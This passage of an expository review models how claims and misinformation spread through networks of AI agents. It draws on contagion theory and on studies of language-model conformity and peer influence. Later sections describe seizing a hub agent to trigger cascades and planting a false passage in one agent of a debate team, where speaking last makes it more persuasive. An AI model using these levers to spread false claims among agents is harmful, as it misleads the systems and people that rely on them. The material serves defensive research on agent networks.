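In a simple example, 1,000 agents form a ring. Each exchanges messages with the two nearest agents on either side and adopts a claim once two of these four contacts assert it. Agents 1 and 2 are the seeds. In the first round, agent 3 reads messages from agents 1, 2, 4 and 5, and adopts the claim because agents 1 and 2 assert it. Agent 1000, on the other side of the seeds, also adopts it. Agent 4 has only one contact that has adopted the claim, agent 2, so it does not adopt until the second round, when agent 3 also asserts the claim. Each round adds one agent at each end, so the claim reaches the whole ring in 499 rounds.

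If the agents are instead linked at random, still with four contacts each, and the two seeds are again linked to each other, the claim can spread only if some agent is in contact with both seeds. The first seed has three other contacts, which have nine other links in total. The second seed also has three other links, each of which could lead to any of about 4,000 link ends, so the chance that one of them leads to a contact of the first seed is about 3 × 9/4,000, or 0.7%. In the other 99.3% of cases, six agents each see one adopter and the claim goes no further.

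If one adopting contact were always enough, the random network would be much the faster of the two.

| | Clustered ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| One adopting contact is enough | 250 rounds | fewer than 10 rounds |
| Two adopting contacts are necessary | 499 rounds | usually stops at the seeds |

### Long ties and wide bridges

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, explain the contrast by the width of the bridges between parts of a network. A long tie links two agents that are otherwise far apart, so a simple contagion needs only one to take a shortcut across the ring. If adoption takes two contacts, the shortcut needs three ties. Two of them convert an agent on the far side, and the third reaches that agent's neighbour, which then has two adopting contacts. A threshold of *a* contacts requires *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, or six for a threshold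 of three and ten for a threshold of four. Random links rarely form this pattern.

Moving ties to create shortcuts can also break routes that already work. At a threshold of two, a claim needs a bridge three ties wide to pass from one neighbourhood to the next. On the ring with four contacts per agent, each bridge is exactly that wide, so moving a single tie can stop the claim at that point. With ten contacts per agent, each bridge is 15 ties wide, so some rewiring speeds up the claim's spread.

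Centola and Macy found the same trade-off in simulations of a grid of 40,000 agents with eight contacts each. With a threshold of two, moderate random rewiring made cascades faster, but once about 10% of the links were random, cascades almost always failed. With a threshold of three, they almost always failed once about 3% of the links were random. In every run, the claim ultimately reached either at least 99% of the agents or less than 1%.

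In this theory, adoption depends on how many different contacts repeat a claim, so three contacts that all copied it from the same message count as three, even though they add no independent evidence.

### When clustering helps

Centola tested the theory on people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He placed members of an online health community in artificial networks, some clustered and some random, with the same number of contacts per person. Participants learned when a contact signed up for a health forum, and could then sign up themselves. Signing up spread faster and further in the clustered networks, reaching about 54% of people on average, compared with 38% in the random ones. People were also more likely to sign up when several contacts had done so.

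The experiment supports the idea of reinforcement, but not a strict threshold. If everyone had needed two contacts, sign-ups in the random networks would have stopped almost immediately. One contact was evidently often enough, and further contacts raised the odds of signing up.

Wan and colleagues worked out how much reinforcement clustering needs. In their model, each exposure leads to adoption with probability *p*₁ until an agent has met a set number of different adopters, and with the higher probability *p*₂ after that. An adopter influences its contacts for *T* rounds. On a random network where everyone has *k* contacts, the claim can spread through single contacts alone if *p*₁ exceeds

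1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))^(1/*T*).

Above this value, an adopter converts at least one of its *k* − 1 other contacts on average before its influence ends. With four contacts, the value is 33% if influence lasts one round and 8% if it lasts five. A claim that stays in an agent's memory file, or on a board that others keep reading, can therefore spread over random links even if each exposure has only a small chance of persuading an agent.

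Clustered networks have an advantage only when *p*₁ is very low and *p*₂ very high. Even in the setting most favourable to clustering, Wan and colleagues found that spread reached at least 5% more of a clustered network in only 22% of the combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂ they examined. In all of these cases, *p*₂ was at least 1.9 times *p*₁. Studies of human peer influence seldom find a ratio above two. Centola's experiment used networks with few contacts per person and a behaviour that probably influenced others only briefly, both of which favour clustering. Banerjee and Moghaddas also found an advantage for clustering among AI agents, which they attribute to a response close to zero without reinforcement and close to one with it.

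Speed is even more sensitive to occasional adoption from one contact. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) simulated 1,000 agents with a threshold of two and an average of four contacts. They kept the links between immediate neighbours on a ring and replaced the others with random ones. The claim spread faster on this network than on the clustered ring once an agent with a single adopting contact had more than a 0.74% chance of adopting per round. The claim spreads between neighbours until it covers a long stretch of the ring. Two random links from that stretch sometimes reach the same distant agent, which then adopts the claim and starts a new stretch.

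Centola and Macy had also tried probabilistic thresholds and still found that random links hindered the spread. But their agents could drop the behaviour, while those in Eckles and colleagues' model kept it forever and exposed their contacts again in every round. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long adopters continue to influence others. An operator of a network of AI agents would need to know both that duration and the chance of adoption from a single source, because even a small chance can matter if exposure is repeated often enough.

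### One model with both kinds of contagion

*Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2004) combines simple and complex contagion in one model. At each step, every agent meets one other at random. If the other is infected, the agent receives a dose of the contagion with probability *p*. An agent remembers the doses from its last *T* meetings and becomes infected when their total reaches its threshold.

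If one dose is always enough to infect an agent, the model is an epidemic model like SIR. If every meeting with an infected agent delivers a dose and it takes several to infect an agent, the model is a threshold model. Doses can vary in size and agents in their thresholds, which gives a range of cases between the two.

For a given memory, the type of spread depends only on *P*₁, the probability that one dose infects an agent, and *P*₂, the probability that two doses do.

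| Type | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic threshold | *P*₁ ≥ *P*₂/2 | a small outbreak grows if *p* is above 1/(*TP*₁) and dies out otherwise |
| Vanishing critical mass | *P*₂/2 > *P*₁ ≥ 1/*T* | a small outbreak grows above the same value, and a large enough one can also grow somewhat below it |
| Pure critical mass | *P*₁ < 1/*T* | a small outbreak always dies out, but a large one may grow |

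The simple contagion in the earlier table had a 30% chance of adoption after one contact and 51% after two. It belongs to the epidemic type because half of 51% is less than 30%. The invented threshold response had a 2% chance after one contact and 5% after two. It has a pure critical mass if each contact counts as one dose and agents remember ten meetings.

The condition is useful because it doesn't require contacts to act independently. With *P*₁ = 0.3, an agent could be 58% likely to adopt after two doses, more than if the doses acted independently, and the population would still behave like an epidemic. Dodds and Watts derived the three types for random meetings and for agents that recover as soon as their remembered doses fall below the threshold. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017), a later overview, leaves more complicated social networks to future work.

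### Tipping points and hysteresis

A tipping point is a level of adoption below which a claim dies out and above which it keeps growing on its own. In one of Dodds and Watts's examples, a contagion that starts with 17.4% of the population disappears, while one that starts with 17.5% eventually reaches 90%. The reproduction number can't reveal such a point because it describes a single infected agent.

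The table applies their equation to agents that remember ten meetings and need two doses to adopt. The middle column gives the tipping point, and the last column gives the level at which adoption settles once it passes that point.

| Chance of a dose per meeting with an adopter | Tipping point | Adoption settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 99% |
| 0.35 | 35% | 84% |
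| 0.30 | none | 0% |

Suppose every meeting with an adopter delivers a dose, and 5% of agents adopt a claim at the start. That is above the tipping point, so the claim spreads to most agents. If an operator then installs a filter that blocks 65% of doses, adoption falls only to 84%. If the filter had been in place from the start, the claim would not have spread from the same 5%, because the tipping point would have been 35%.

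The same agents under the same conditions can settle at 84% adoption or at zero, depending on what happened before, an effect called hysteresis. To clear the claim, the operator would have to block about 68% of doses or correct enough agents at the same time to push adoption below the tipping point.

Hysteresis also lets a belief outlast the pressure that established it. Suppose agents on the ring drop the claim whenever fewer than two of their four contacts assert it. If the two seeds stop promoting the claim before anyone else adopts it, each has only one adopting contact, so the claim disappears. One round later, there are four adopters in a row, each with at least two adopting contacts, so the claim survives even if the seeds stop promoting it.

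After the whole ring has adopted the claim, correcting ten neighbouring agents at once removes it from them only temporarily. The agents at either end of the corrected group still have two adopting contacts, so the group adopts the claim again from the ends inward, and all ten hold it within five rounds. Lasting immunity works much better. The claim can't spread past an agent that can never adopt it, because the next agent along has only one adopting contact. Under simple contagion, blocking the same route would take two immune agents side by side.

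Granovetter's and Watts's models assume that adopters never change their minds. Whether AI agents show hysteresis depends on how readily they abandon a claim, which researchers have to measure separately from how readily they adopt it. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured abandonment separately and found that consensus persisted. The tipping point also matters for committed agents, who can keep applying the initial pressure indefinitely.

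### Why hubs can be easy or hard to convert

Hubs are easy to infect in epidemic models, but in threshold models this depends on whether an agent's threshold is a count or a fraction of its contacts. A count fits an agent that considers only the contacts asserting a claim, while a fraction fits one that also treats the silence or disagreement of its other contacts as evidence against the claim.

Suppose a random 5% of a large population has adopted a claim. The table compares an ordinary agent with a hub under each rule.

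| Threshold | Chance that an agent with 5 contacts adopts | Chance that a hub with 100 contacts adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Two contacts | 2% | 96% |
| 20% of contacts | 23% | almost zero |

Under the count rule, the hub needs two adopters and has five on average. Under the fraction rule, it needs 20, while the ordinary agent needs only one. This helps explain Watts's finding that very unequal degrees make random networks less vulnerable to random seeds, the opposite of their effect in epidemic models. The agents that a single contact can convert have few links to pass the claim on, and the hubs are hard to convert. Baumann and Starnini found that their AI agents follow neither rule exactly.

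A hub that resists conversion can still start a large cascade if an attacker takes it over directly instead of persuading it. In Watts's model, a seed with *k* contacts sets off a large cascade with probability 1 − (1 − *S*)^*k*, where *S* is the share of the network in the largest connected group of vulnerable agents. If *S* is 5%, a seed with four contacts sets off a large cascade 19% of the time, and one with 100 contacts does so 99% of the time.

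The hub's influence then depends on the thresholds of the agents around it. In a star network, each outer agent reads only the hub. If the threshold is a fraction of an agent's sources, the hub can convert every outer agent, because it is 100% of what each one sees. If each outer agent needs two sources, the hub converts none of them. Links between the outer agents would change that, because the first few converts could supply the second source.

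Dodds and Watts suggest that the most easily influenced individuals may matter more than the best connected ones, because they determine *P*₁. An operator with a limited budget could therefore protect the most easily influenced agents before the hubs. The case for doing so is strongest when the hubs are hard to convert and attackers cannot take them over.

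## Measuring one agent's response and predicting the cascade

Epidemic and threshold theories both assume a response curve. With language models, researchers can measure the curve and then see which theory it fits. Two studies from late 2026 did this and used the measured responses in network simulations. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured when an agent accepts a claim, and Baumann and Starnini measured when it shares a post.

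### How many peers it takes

Banerjee and Moghaddas told a model that some number of its ten peers had accepted a claim and that the rest had not given an opinion. The model had to reply with one word, "adopt" or "decline". They read the model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next word, instead of collecting many replies. If the score for "adopt" exceeds the score for "decline" by *d*, the probability of adoption is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The researchers repeated this for every number of accepting peers from 0 to 10, which gave a complete response curve with no sampling noise.

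The claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model can't look up and which have no moral content. Changing the temperature makes a claim more or less plausible. The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Banerjee and Moghaddas repeated them with Mistral 7B and with claims about commuting times.

The curves were S-shaped. The first few endorsements usually had little effect, and then adoption rose steeply, as in a complex contagion. Each curve's threshold is the number of peers at which adoption reaches 50%. Mistral's threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

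The threshold also depended on who the peers were. Qwen accepted a plausible forecast from three professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 peers (interpolated between nine and ten) if they were known for spreading rumours. The agent's own instructions mattered most. A credulous agent needed only one peer, while a hardened one ignored all ten. Plausibility affected only the trusting agent, whose instructions fell between these extremes.

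These influences roughly add up. A statistical model in which the claim, the source and the agent's disposition each shift the threshold by a fixed amount explained 92% of the variation for Qwen and 80% for Mistral. An authoritative source can therefore make up for an implausible claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas propose that all three act through a single quantity, how well the claim fits the language model's existing beliefs. As evidence, they report that one dimension captures 98% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds. But they tested only three levels of plausibility, so their method could have found at most three dimensions, which makes the high figure less surprising.

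The instructions may partly explain the S-shape. The standard persona included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which is close to a threshold rule. The other personas also specified how much weight to give peers. The experiment shows that a short instruction can make the same model accept a claim from a single contact, require several, or never accept it. It is weaker evidence about how an agent without such an instruction would respond.

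### Thirty agents on a network

Banerjee and Moghaddas next placed 30 agents on networks with an average of six contacts per agent. They seeded 12% of the agents with a borderline claim, a forecast of 36°C, and ran each simulation for 15 steps. At every step, they asked each undecided agent the adoption question again, with the current share of believers among its contacts. The table gives the average final share of believers over 100 runs per network, along with the two replications.

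| Model and claim | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, commuting time | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The claim spread further on the clustered network in all three cases, which is the classic sign of complex contagion, but the individual runs overlapped a good deal. In the main experiment, a clustered-network run was larger than a random-network run in about 68% of pairings, counting ties as half. In the replications, the figure was about 60%.

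The researchers made this comparison only for claims near the boundary between spreading and dying out, where the layout of the network can affect the outcome most. The random networks were also unusually dense. Each agent had six contacts among only 29 other agents, so any two of its contacts had about a one in five chance of being connected to each other. In a random network of thousands of agents, that chance would be close to zero, so the contrast with a clustered network could be larger. Repeated questioning tends to reduce that contrast, as Eckles and colleagues found for occasional adoption from one contact. An agent with a 2% chance of adopting per step has a 26% chance over 15 steps, even if none of its other contacts ever adopts.

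In a separate set of runs on networks with a few hubs, the same claim under the same conditions near the boundary sometimes spread to almost the whole population and sometimes stayed with a minority. Few individual runs may therefore have ended near the averages in the table. If failed runs stayed at the initial 12% and successful ones reached everyone, an average of 0.67 would mean that about 62% of runs succeeded, and an average of 0.43 would mean that about 35% did.

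To test for hysteresis, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve, the probability that an agent that already believes the claim keeps believing it. They then raised the share of committed agents from zero to 40% and lowered it again. Once the population reached full adoption, it stayed there even after the last committed agent was removed. The gap between the rising and falling paths was widest for the implausible claim, which took the most pressure to establish but was then almost as stable as the others.

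This test starts its downward path from unanimity, where an agent sees only believers. It therefore shows that a unanimous population keeps believing a claim without outside help, but not how many agents an operator would have to correct to break the consensus.

### Why the number of contacts matters

Banerjee and Moghaddas converted the number of believers among each agent's contacts to a count out of ten. Their simulation therefore assumed a fraction rule, in which one believer among three contacts has the same effect as ten among 30. Baumann and Starnini tested that assumption by telling Mistral 7B that *m* of the *k* peers it followed supported a post, then asking whether it would share the post. They asked 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, and the proportion of yes answers is the response *f*(*m*, *k*). Covering 147 values of *k* between 1 and 155 took about two million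 queries for each post.

The posts were four short political slogans. The table gives the probability that an agent shares a post when one of its contacts has shared it. The last column is the reproduction number on a random network where everyone has three contacts. A new sharer has two contacts left to persuade, so the number is 2*f*(1, 3).

| Post | One of two contacts shared | One of three contacts shared | New sharers per sharer |
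|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On such a network, the gun post would behave like an epidemic above its threshold and could spread from a single sharer. The other three would die out unless many agents shared them at the start. All four cases use the same model, prompt and network, and differ only in the text of the post. Baumann and Starnini haven't tested whether the gun post would keep its advantage if reworded.

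The same post can also shift from simple to complex contagion as agents gain contacts. An agent with three contacts may need only one of them to share the gun post before sharing it too, while an agent with ten needs several. With two sharers among ten contacts, the model shared each post, including the gun post, at most 1% of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the same fraction, it shared them between 20% and 94% of the time.

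The next table shows where the response reaches 50% for agents with many contacts. The ranges cover the four posts, and the last column converts the fractions to counts.

| Contacts | Fraction that must share | Number that must share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Agents with more contacts tip at a lower fraction but a higher count. This fits neither a fraction rule, which would make the middle column constant, nor a count rule, which would make the last column constant. A hub is therefore harder to convert than a count rule predicts but easier than a fraction rule predicts.

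### Repeated exposure

In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post, and it has no memory of having declined before. It avoids sharing only if it declines every time. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*))(1 − *f*(2, *k*)) … (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing at the first exposure, 30% at the second and 60% at the third. The probability that it has shared is 10% after one exposure, 37% after two and 75% after three. If *f* is the same at every exposure, the formula reduces to the one for simple contagion. If *f* rises with *m*, the contagion is complex by Wan and colleagues' test.

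The formula implies that each agent behaves as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at random from the distribution *F* at the start, and shared once that many contacts had shared. The threshold models of Granovetter and Watts therefore apply even though the agents decide by chance at each exposure. The final size of a cascade also doesn't depend on the order in which agents decide.

### Predicting a cascade of a thousand agents

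To get from one agent to a population, Baumann and Starnini used a mean-field theory, which replaces the particular contacts of each agent with averages. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared the post. That agent was either a seed, with probability *ρ*₀, or was persuaded by its other contacts, so

*q* = *ρ*₀ + (1 − *ρ*₀) Σₖ (*kp*ₖ/*z*) *A*(*k*, *q*).

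As in Watts's condition, *kp*ₖ/*z* is the probability that a link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. *A*(*k*, *q*) is the probability that such an agent shares when each of its other *k* − 1 contacts has shared with probability *q*. It is an average of *F*(*m*, *k*) over the possible numbers of sharing contacts:

*A*(*k*, *q*) = Σₘ C(*k* − 1, *m*) *q*^*m* (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1 − *m*) *F*(*m*, *k*)

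where C(*k* − 1, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* contacts out of *k* − 1. To solve the equation, one starts from *q* = 0, computes the right-hand side, puts the result back in and repeats until *q* stops changing. A similar average over all *k* contacts then gives the final share of agents that have shared the post.

Suppose, for example, that everyone on a large random network has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have shared it. The equation becomes *q* = *ρ*₀ + (1 − *ρ*₀)(3*q*² − 2*q*³). With 10% of agents as seeds, *q* settles at 1/6, and the post reaches 22% of the population. With 12%, *q* rises to 1, and the post reaches practically everyone. Two seeds on such a network usually trigger no further sharing, but a complex contagion can still spread throughout it if enough agents start at once.

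Baumann and Starnini compared the theory with simulations in which Mistral 7B made every decision. Each network had 1,000 agents. Two networks were random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third averaged about six, but most of its agents had three to five contacts, while the largest hub had up to 155. The table gives the smallest share of seeds at which the theory predicts that a post will reach at least half of the agents.

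| Post | Random, 2 contacts on average | Random, 5 contacts on average | Unequal, about 6 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Police defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration stopped | more than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

The language-model simulations closely matched these predictions, except that two posts spread at slightly lower seed shares than expected. On the sparse network, the gun post spread from a seed of 1.6% to about 73% of all agents. That is almost every agent it could have reached, since about a fifth of the agents on such a network lie outside its largest connected group.

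The table also shows that the effect of adding links depends on what is spreading. Going from two contacts to five made it harder for the gun post to spread but easier for the other three. When an agent has few contacts, a single sharer is a large part of what it sees, and for the gun post that was usually enough to make the agent share too. For every post, the network with unequal degrees needed fewer seeds than the random network of similar density. Unequal degrees had the opposite effect in Watts's model because hubs there needed the same fraction of their contacts to share as other nodes did, whereas Mistral's hubs needed a smaller fraction.

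This agreement is impressive in practice but not surprising, as Baumann and Starnini point out. Their agents see only the post, *m* and *k*, so a table of responses to those three inputs describes them completely. The comparison shows that two million questions to a single agent can replace a large simulation, but not that deployed agents, which see much more, are equally predictable. The theory also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to each other, so it can't be used to repeat Banerjee and Moghaddas's comparison of clustered and random networks.

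### The cost of ignoring degree

An operator would probably prefer to measure one curve and use it for every agent. Baumann and Starnini tested this shortcut by averaging their curves over all the degrees in a network, so that the response depended only on the fraction of contacts that had shared. On the unequal network, the predicted final share was off by an average of 0.17 to 0.38, depending on the post. The shortcut predicted too much spread for three posts on all the networks and for the gun post on the two denser ones.

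The error was so large because the average gave each degree the same weight, however few agents had it. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the unequal network but 94% of the weight in the average. The resulting curve resembled that of a hub, so the theory predicted that almost any seed would start a large cascade, but small seeds hardly spread. Nearly all of the average error came from seed shares at which one version of the theory predicted a large cascade and the other did not, and at those shares the forecast was almost completely wrong.

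When Baumann and Starnini weighted each degree in the average by how often a cascade would reach it, the mean-field theory's mean error across all posts and networks fell from 0.14 to 0.08. On the unequal network, the error fell from 0.36 to 0.04 for "Migration must be stopped" but stayed at 0.15 for the gun post. Such an average may therefore be good enough for some posts, but an operator could not know which ones without measuring the effect of degree.

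For the gun post on the sparse network, the shortcut erred in the dangerous direction, predicting no large cascade when the simulations produced one. When a third of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the plain average put the agent's chance of sharing it at 45%, but agents with three contacts shared it 82% of the time.

If every agent has the same number of contacts, averaging introduces no error. When the researchers rewired such a network to make the number of contacts more unequal, while keeping the average at seven, the error rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30. Measurement errors matter most near a tipping point. If each extra sharer leads to 0.9 further sharers, a small initial error grows tenfold (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). Predicting whether a post will take off is therefore harder than predicting how far it will spread once it has.

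### Majorities and group size

Measurements in which every agent sees every other are much cheaper, and researchers made them earlier. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of the other agents' current choices between two arbitrary letters and asked which one it supported. Let *M* be the share supporting the first letter minus the share supporting the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first letter was close to

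*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β*M*)]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, differs between models and is unrelated to the infection rate in the epidemic equations.

Suppose 60% of a group supports the first letter, so *M* is 0.2. If β is 2, each agent chooses that letter 69% of the time, so the majority grows. If β is 0.8, the figure is 58%, so the majority shrinks. The boundary between growth and shrinkage is at β = 1. Complete agreement requires a higher β, about half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

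For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how many agents could reach agreement in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

The tanh curve is a complex contagion in the sense used here. With β = 2, an agent in a group of 50 picks a letter that nobody else supports 1.8% of the time, and a single supporter raises this to only 2.1%. However, every agent that doesn't support one letter supports the other, whereas Banerjee and Moghaddas described the remaining peers as undecided. A lone supporter therefore has little effect partly because everyone else visibly supports the other letter.

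A weaker majority force makes agreement harder to reach but gives minorities more influence. If 10% of a group supports a letter, an agent chooses it 0.8% of the time when β = 3 and 8% of the time when β = 1.5. This only partly matches Baumann and Starnini's finding that agents with many contacts respond to a smaller fraction of them, because the tipping point in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment stays at half the group by symmetry. Baumann and Starnini's forecasts failed badly when they applied their curve for 155 contacts to every agent. When they read the curve as a fraction of contacts, it predicted that even a 0.5% seed would take over every network, and when they read it as a number of contacts, it predicted almost no spread.

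The majority force may not always weaken as groups grow, either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the measurement with nine models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. In the three models they checked, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly across groups of 20 to 500. The newer models, the prompt wording and the use of real opinions may all have contributed to the difference.

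The models also preferred some real opinions to others, so the researchers added a bias *h* to the formula, giving *P* = ½{1 + tanh[β(*M* + *h*)]}. With β = 2, the theory implies that a group that starts in consensus can stay there for a long time even if its agents are biased toward the other opinion, as long as *h* is below about 0.27. An agent with a bias that strong picks its preferred opinion 74% of the time when the group is evenly split. More than 60% of opinion pairs were in the range where consensus can persist this way for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. This is hysteresis, as in Banerjee and Moghaddas's result.

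De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the group-size experiment left out memory, stakes and a correct answer to isolate conformity. A group that agrees on a letter might behave quite differently when its members know the correct answer.

### Stronger models and peers who give reasons

Whether the S-shaped curves carry over to current systems depends partly on the model. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measured how six recent models' answers changed with the number of other participants. The title refers to Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people agreed with a group's obviously wrong answers. When ten participants chose an alternative that the model sometimes gave on its own, Claude Opus 5.5's choices moved towards it by 33 percentage points and Gemini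 3.8 Flash's by 73. When the alternative was far-fetched, no model moved by more than two points. Frontier models can thus still be swayed by peers towards plausible answers, but they seem to resist implausible ones better than Qwen2.5-3B, which accepted even implausible temperatures when enough peers gave them.

Small models can be unusually easy to sway on questions with a right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models against seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to it in 13% of cases on average, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did so in 41%, and no other model exceeded 17%. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the average to 7%. Larger models may be easier to sway on matters of opinion, since De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to follow majorities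 more closely. Predictions based on a curve measured on one small model could therefore overestimate the spread of false facts and underestimate the spread of a shared opinion.

The peers' labels also mattered. Soffer and colleagues assigned models and peers to arbitrary blue and green groups. A unanimous majority from a model's own group persuaded it in 16% of cases, compared with 4% for one from the other group. A response that depends only on *m* and *k* omits this effect of group membership.

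Both main studies represent peers only as counts, whereas real agents send arguments. This may be the largest gap between these measurements and real agent networks. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a peer's reasoning without its answer moved a model's decision by 1.31 logits, while the answer without the reasoning moved it by 0.59. For an exactly undecided model, these shifts would move the probability from 50% to 79% and 64%, respectively.

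One peer's answer and explanation can be enough to change a model's answer. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, paired open-weight models that had given opposite answers and let one reconsider after reading the other's answer and explanation. They scored the change from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete reversal, and most pairs scored above 0.5. Confidence did not protect models from this influence. When working alone, Gemma 3 27B gave 99.95% of texts in a sarcasm test the same label every time, but it still scored 0.89 when a peer disagreed. The result depended more on which model was reconsidering than on which peer it read, which supports protecting the most easily influenced agents first.

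Additional peers can still increase the effect when the response is not S-shaped. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on three sets of questions that they could answer correctly. A single wrong peer switched 11%, 37% and 43% of the answers in the three sets, and each increase in the number of wrong peers switched more. A wrong majority with one dissenter switched 15%, 46% and 55%, so one peer alone had about three quarters of that effect, although the dissenter also reduced the majority's influence. On these tasks, the first wrong peer accounted for much of the effect, which is closer to simple contagion than to either S-shaped curve.

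Baumann and Starnini's formula treats every exposure as a fresh chance, because their agents don't remember that they have already declined. An agent that remembers might defend its earlier decision, and further exposures would then have less effect than the formula predicts. Laustsen and colleagues saw something similar with agents that could see their own earlier answers. In 7–15% of encounters, depending on the task, a model became more attached to its original answer after a peer disagreed.

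The sharing experiment also did not measure belief. Its prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and the posts were political demands, which are neither true nor false. Such an agent might share a post because it is popular, without relying on it for anything. An agent checking a figure for a report has a different task and probably a different response curve.

Prediction may still be possible when agents exchange arguments. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents, using four small models. Over eight rounds, the agents sent each other short messages with one supporting reason. The researchers fitted an equation similar to De Marzo and colleagues' formula to the observed changes of opinion. Given only the initial opinions, the equation predicted individual agents' later positions better than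 standard alternatives, including on types of network not used for fitting. On mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer influenced their contacts more than agents with the wrong one, and majorities switched from wrong to right more often than the reverse. This advantage for correct answers should slow a false claim whenever some agents can work out the truth, but a model that only counts supporters can't account for it.

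## Experiments with a false claim planted in a team of agents

In small teams, researchers can watch agents pass on a false claim in their own words. They usually give one agent the claim, let the team discuss a task, and compare the result with that of a team that never received the claim. Most of these teams have three to six members, so the experiments show more about how one source affects its contacts than about long cascades.

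### One misinformed agent among three

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which no agent lies. Some agents read a false passage before the discussion, as might happen after a bad web search, and treat it as part of the task. The teams filled blanks in sentences, judged whether actions were ethical and answered factual questions that take several steps. Each team had three copies of Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. A false passage about the question lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by at most six points.

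The researchers compared each debate with a vote among three copies that answered separately, with the same number misinformed. Even without discussion, a vote can keep one agent's error out of the final answer. Suppose an agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but 60% of the time after reading the passage. If three agents answer independently and vote, the majority is wrong 10% of the time when none has read it, 23% when one has and 65% when all three have.

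With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote. On the ethics questions, debate was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the team voted at the end. In the debate, the misinformed agent could try to persuade the others before they voted.

The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than its uninformed teammates, however. Becker and colleagues took the cases in which an uninformed agent disagreed with a teammate and checked whether it held the teammate's answer one turn later. Between the first two turns, agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer less often than an uninformed teammate's in all nine combinations of model and task, though two of the nine differences were within the margin of error. Between the next two turns, there was no difference. Part of the early gap arose because uninformed teammates who disagree usually have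 the right answer.

The false answer spread because the agent holding it often disagreed with its teammates. A misinformed agent disagreed with its teammate in 50–93% of pairs, compared with 7–39% for an uninformed agent. Debates therefore averaged 0.17 to 0.53 switches towards the misinformed agent's answer, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed peer's. In epidemic terms, the false claim had more exposures but no higher chance of transmission per exposure.

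Speaking order also affected how often the false answer spread. Teammates who disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, and in 0–17% when it spoke first. All three agents had the same number of contacts, so a network diagram would not have distinguished them. Under a consensus rule that takes the last speaker's answer, a misinformed agent that spoke last could decide the outcome alone.

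Llama 3.3 70B wrote the false passages, and these debates used only those that both GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B had judged misleading. On the two tasks with two answer choices, these passages harmed single agents three to seven times as much as the other false passages did, so an average false passage would probably harm a team less.

### A false witness

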